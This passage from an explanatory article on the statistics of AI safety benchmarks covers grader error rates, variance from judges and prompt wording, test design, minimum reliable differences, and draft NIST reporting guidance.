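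Having experts read the 24 flagged answers takes much less work. Suppose they confirm four as unsafe. The upper limit for four failures in 1,000 is 0.91%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives just over 1%. This is lower than the limit from labelling 5,000 safe answers, because the testers no longer need to estimate how many of the 24 flags were false alarms. The limit now depends more on sensitivity, though, which testers can check only by using answers they know to be unsafe or by reading some of the answers that passed.

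### Where the normal approximation fails

The calculations with 1.645 standard errors assume normally distributed errors. With a standard error of 1.25 points, the two-sided 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from −2.0% to 2.9%. A violation rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation is poor here.

It is poor mainly because the estimate of specificity depends on only four mistakes. Four mistakes in 200 give an estimated false-alarm rate of 2%, but an exact binomial calculation gives a range of 0.55% to 5.0%. If the rate were 0.55%, most of the flagged answers would be real failures and the corrected violation rate would be 2.1%. If it were above 2.4%, the corrected violation rate would be negative.

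The usual formula for the standard error is misleading when the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader had passed all 200 safe answers, its estimated specificity would be 100% with a standard error of zero, and the testers would treat all 24 flags as real. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would account for 15 of the flags.

The same problem affects simple violation rates. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 500 often has no failures on a 500-prompt benchmark, and the usual 95% confidence interval is then 0% to 0%. For such a chatbot, the interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time instead of 95%.

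Testers can use exact binomial limits for simple counts, as in the table of failures above. For a corrected rate, they can simulate many plausible combinations of flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity, apply the correction to each, and take the value that 95% of the results fall below as the upper limit.

### Errors that more answers cannot reduce

The error budget still leaves out anything that stayed the same throughout the test, such as the judge model and the wording of its instructions. Messing measured the effect of varying these. Four chatbots gave 141 usable answers to 36 AILuminate prompts. Three judge models then each graded every answer eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

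The judges considered 94% of the answers safe, and they agreed about most of them. Disagreement between judges about which answers were unsafe was still the largest source of variance, at 44%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. A weak judge doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because its share of the variance was higher when all three judges were leading commercial models. The wordings were paraphrases by a language model, so people writing their own instructions might differ more.

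The 44% rises to 87% under a statistical model better suited to very high pass rates, so testers can't apply it to other benchmarks as a constant. Judge disagreement is the largest source under both models.

Leaving out variation from the choice of judge and wording matters more as the test gets larger. Suppose the choice of answers contributes a standard error of 1 point on a 500-answer test, while the choice of judge and wording contributes 0.5 points regardless of the number of answers. Conventional intervals include only the first error, which shrinks as answers are added.

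| Answers | Conventional standard error | Full standard error | How often a conventional 95% interval contains the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 points | 1.12 points | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.32 points | 0.59 points | 71% |
| 50,000 | 0.10 points | 0.51 points | 30% |

In Messing's safety data, conventional 95% intervals contained the right value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that also accounted for the other sources of uncertainty. For ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%.

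In an equivalence test, an interval that is too narrow has an upper limit that is too low. A developer with a huge benchmark and a lenient judge could appear to show that the violation rate is below almost any margin.

The developer might not need luck to get a favorable result, because anyone who can run a benchmark privately can try several configurations and report the best. In a simulation based on the safety data, Messing found that choosing the best of ten configurations raised the expected score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far larger than most differences between leading models. Fixing the judge, its instructions and the number of runs in advance prevents this, for the same reason as fixing the margin.

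### Where to spend the next test

Testers with limited resources should find the largest source of error before deciding what to add. In the error budget with 200 safe answers, uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 80% of the variance. Testing another 1,000 answers would reduce the standard error only from 1.25 to 1.19 points, while labelling another 200 safe answers would reduce it to 0.96. With 5,000 safe answers, the sample of tested answers accounts for 86% of the variance, and further labels would reduce the standard error by almost nothing.

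The best number of each kind of answer is proportional to the standard deviation one such answer contributes, divided by the square root of its cost. In this example, an answer of either kind contributes about the same variation, so if both kinds cost the same, the testers should use roughly as many labelled safe answers as tested ones. If an expert label costs 100 times as much as an automatic test, they should test about 11 answers for each label.

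A similar choice arises between new prompts and repeated runs. For the chatbot that fails half the time on 20 of 500 prompts, running all 500 prompts twice gives a standard error of 0.54 percentage points for its violation rate on prompts of this kind. Running 1,000 different prompts once takes the same number of answers and lowers the standard error to 0.44 points. Repeated runs are better if the claim is only about the original prompts, or if new prompts are too expensive to write.

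| Largest source of error | What to add |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | New prompts, with one run each |
| Varying answers to a fixed set of prompts | More runs |
| Judges that disagree about particular answers | More judges, or more answers |
| Uncertain false-alarm rate | Expert review of flagged answers, or more labelled safe answers |
| A mistake that all the judges share | Human labels |

Testers can find the largest source of error with a small pilot. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs (450 requests), with at least two judges on some of the items. The testers then use a statistical model to estimate the variance from each source and project the error for different designs. Because they want the error in the score itself, the projection includes overall effects, such as the effect of wording, which the relative-error formula leaves out. In simulations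 that met the model's assumptions, this method identified the most useful design change 98% of the time.

The projection is worth doing because the most useful change isn't always obvious. For the AILuminate answers, judge disagreement was the largest source of variance, but doubling the number of answers would have reduced the variance most, by 39%, because disagreements about particular answers also average out over more answers. Using only one judge would have roughly doubled the variance. For the same 141 answers, three judges with three wordings each would halve the standard error compared with a single verdict per answer, but would require nine verdicts per answer. Three judges with all five wordings and eight repetitions would require 120 verdicts per answer and reduce the error by only another 3%.

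On MMLU, the knowledge test, Messing found that the choice of questions mattered most and the wording hardly mattered. A plan that ran every question three times wasted two thirds of its requests. The best plan used new questions until it ran out of the 200 in the pool, then varied the wording. Its error was half that of a standard test at the same cost.

A pilot with only three wordings gives little information about how much wordings vary, so a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. Simulating new data from the fitted model (a parametric bootstrap) can correct the interval.

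### Publishing the smallest reliable difference

Readers of a leaderboard can't run a pilot, so the benchmark's developers need to tell them which score gaps to ignore. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides a good model from another part of AI safety research. It audits tests of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

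Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores was noise. The audit lists each test's average score, its standard deviation, and how far apart two single runs must score for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising concepts from five features (sae-probes) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
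| Predicting when a feature is active from a written description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading association, using 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Removing a misleading association, using 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others, using 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Readers don't need to know statistics to use such a table. A gap of 0.02 exceeds the minimum reliable difference on the first test but not on the last, where that minimum is almost as large as the score.

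The minimum reliable difference is 3.93 standard deviations, whereas the classical formula for the smallest detectable difference gives 2.77. The classical formula assumes testers know the standard deviation exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true value could be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. To allow for this uncertainty, Chanin replaces the formula's 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t-distribution.

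Averaging several runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold, but the audit's shortcut thresholds are too low. They are about 1.6 standard deviations for three runs and 1.0 for five, while the audit's own formula gives 2.3 and 1.5. With the shortcuts, chance alone would produce a "reliable" difference in roughly 12% to 15% of comparisons instead of 5%.

The thresholds cover only the noise from rerunning a test, not the variation from retraining a model. When Chanin trained four similar kinds of autoencoder three times each, the kinds could be distinguished with confidence on only seven of 34 measures. On several of the others, a different kind scored best in each round of training. Similarly, a safety developer who compares two training methods using one chatbot from each can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the methods or from chance variation in training, however often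 the benchmark is rerun.

Low noise doesn't make a test valid. Chanin damaged an autoencoder by scrambling the part that translates features back into the model's activity. On sae-probes, one of the least noisy tests, the damaged and intact versions both scored 0.881.

A safety benchmark could publish the same kind of table, but the table should list a minimum reliable difference for several violation rates, such as 0.5%, 2% and 10%, because the random error depends on the violation rate.

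### What NIST asks evaluators to report

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a set of general, voluntary practices that the US standards agency has proposed for testing language models and reporting benchmark results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. It was still a draft in June, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

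The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The comment from Princeton University describes its practices on analysis and reporting in more detail:

- Evaluators should analyse uncertainty from two sources that add together, a model's varying answers and the choice of test items.
- They should recognise that the prompt format and the test environment "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the analysis leaves out.
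- They should consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.
- They should qualify their claims.

Item-level results would let outsiders make paired comparisons and estimate how much the choice of items matters. With transcripts, they could also read the flagged answers and count the false alarms. For a safety benchmark, this might be more useful than a confidence interval, which could be narrow and still leave out the grader's errors.

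The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They recommend several runs per task and argue that evaluators shouldn't present a single run as proof that a system is reliable. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

International guidance is developing along similar lines. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. ISED, whose guide belongs to a series by the same network, asks evaluators to report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and to disclose the extent to which people checked any automatic grading. When a violation rate is close to the noise floor, that disclosure should include the number of safe answers used to measure false alarms, since a specificity of 0.98 is a much less precise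 estimate when it comes from 200 answers than from 5,000.
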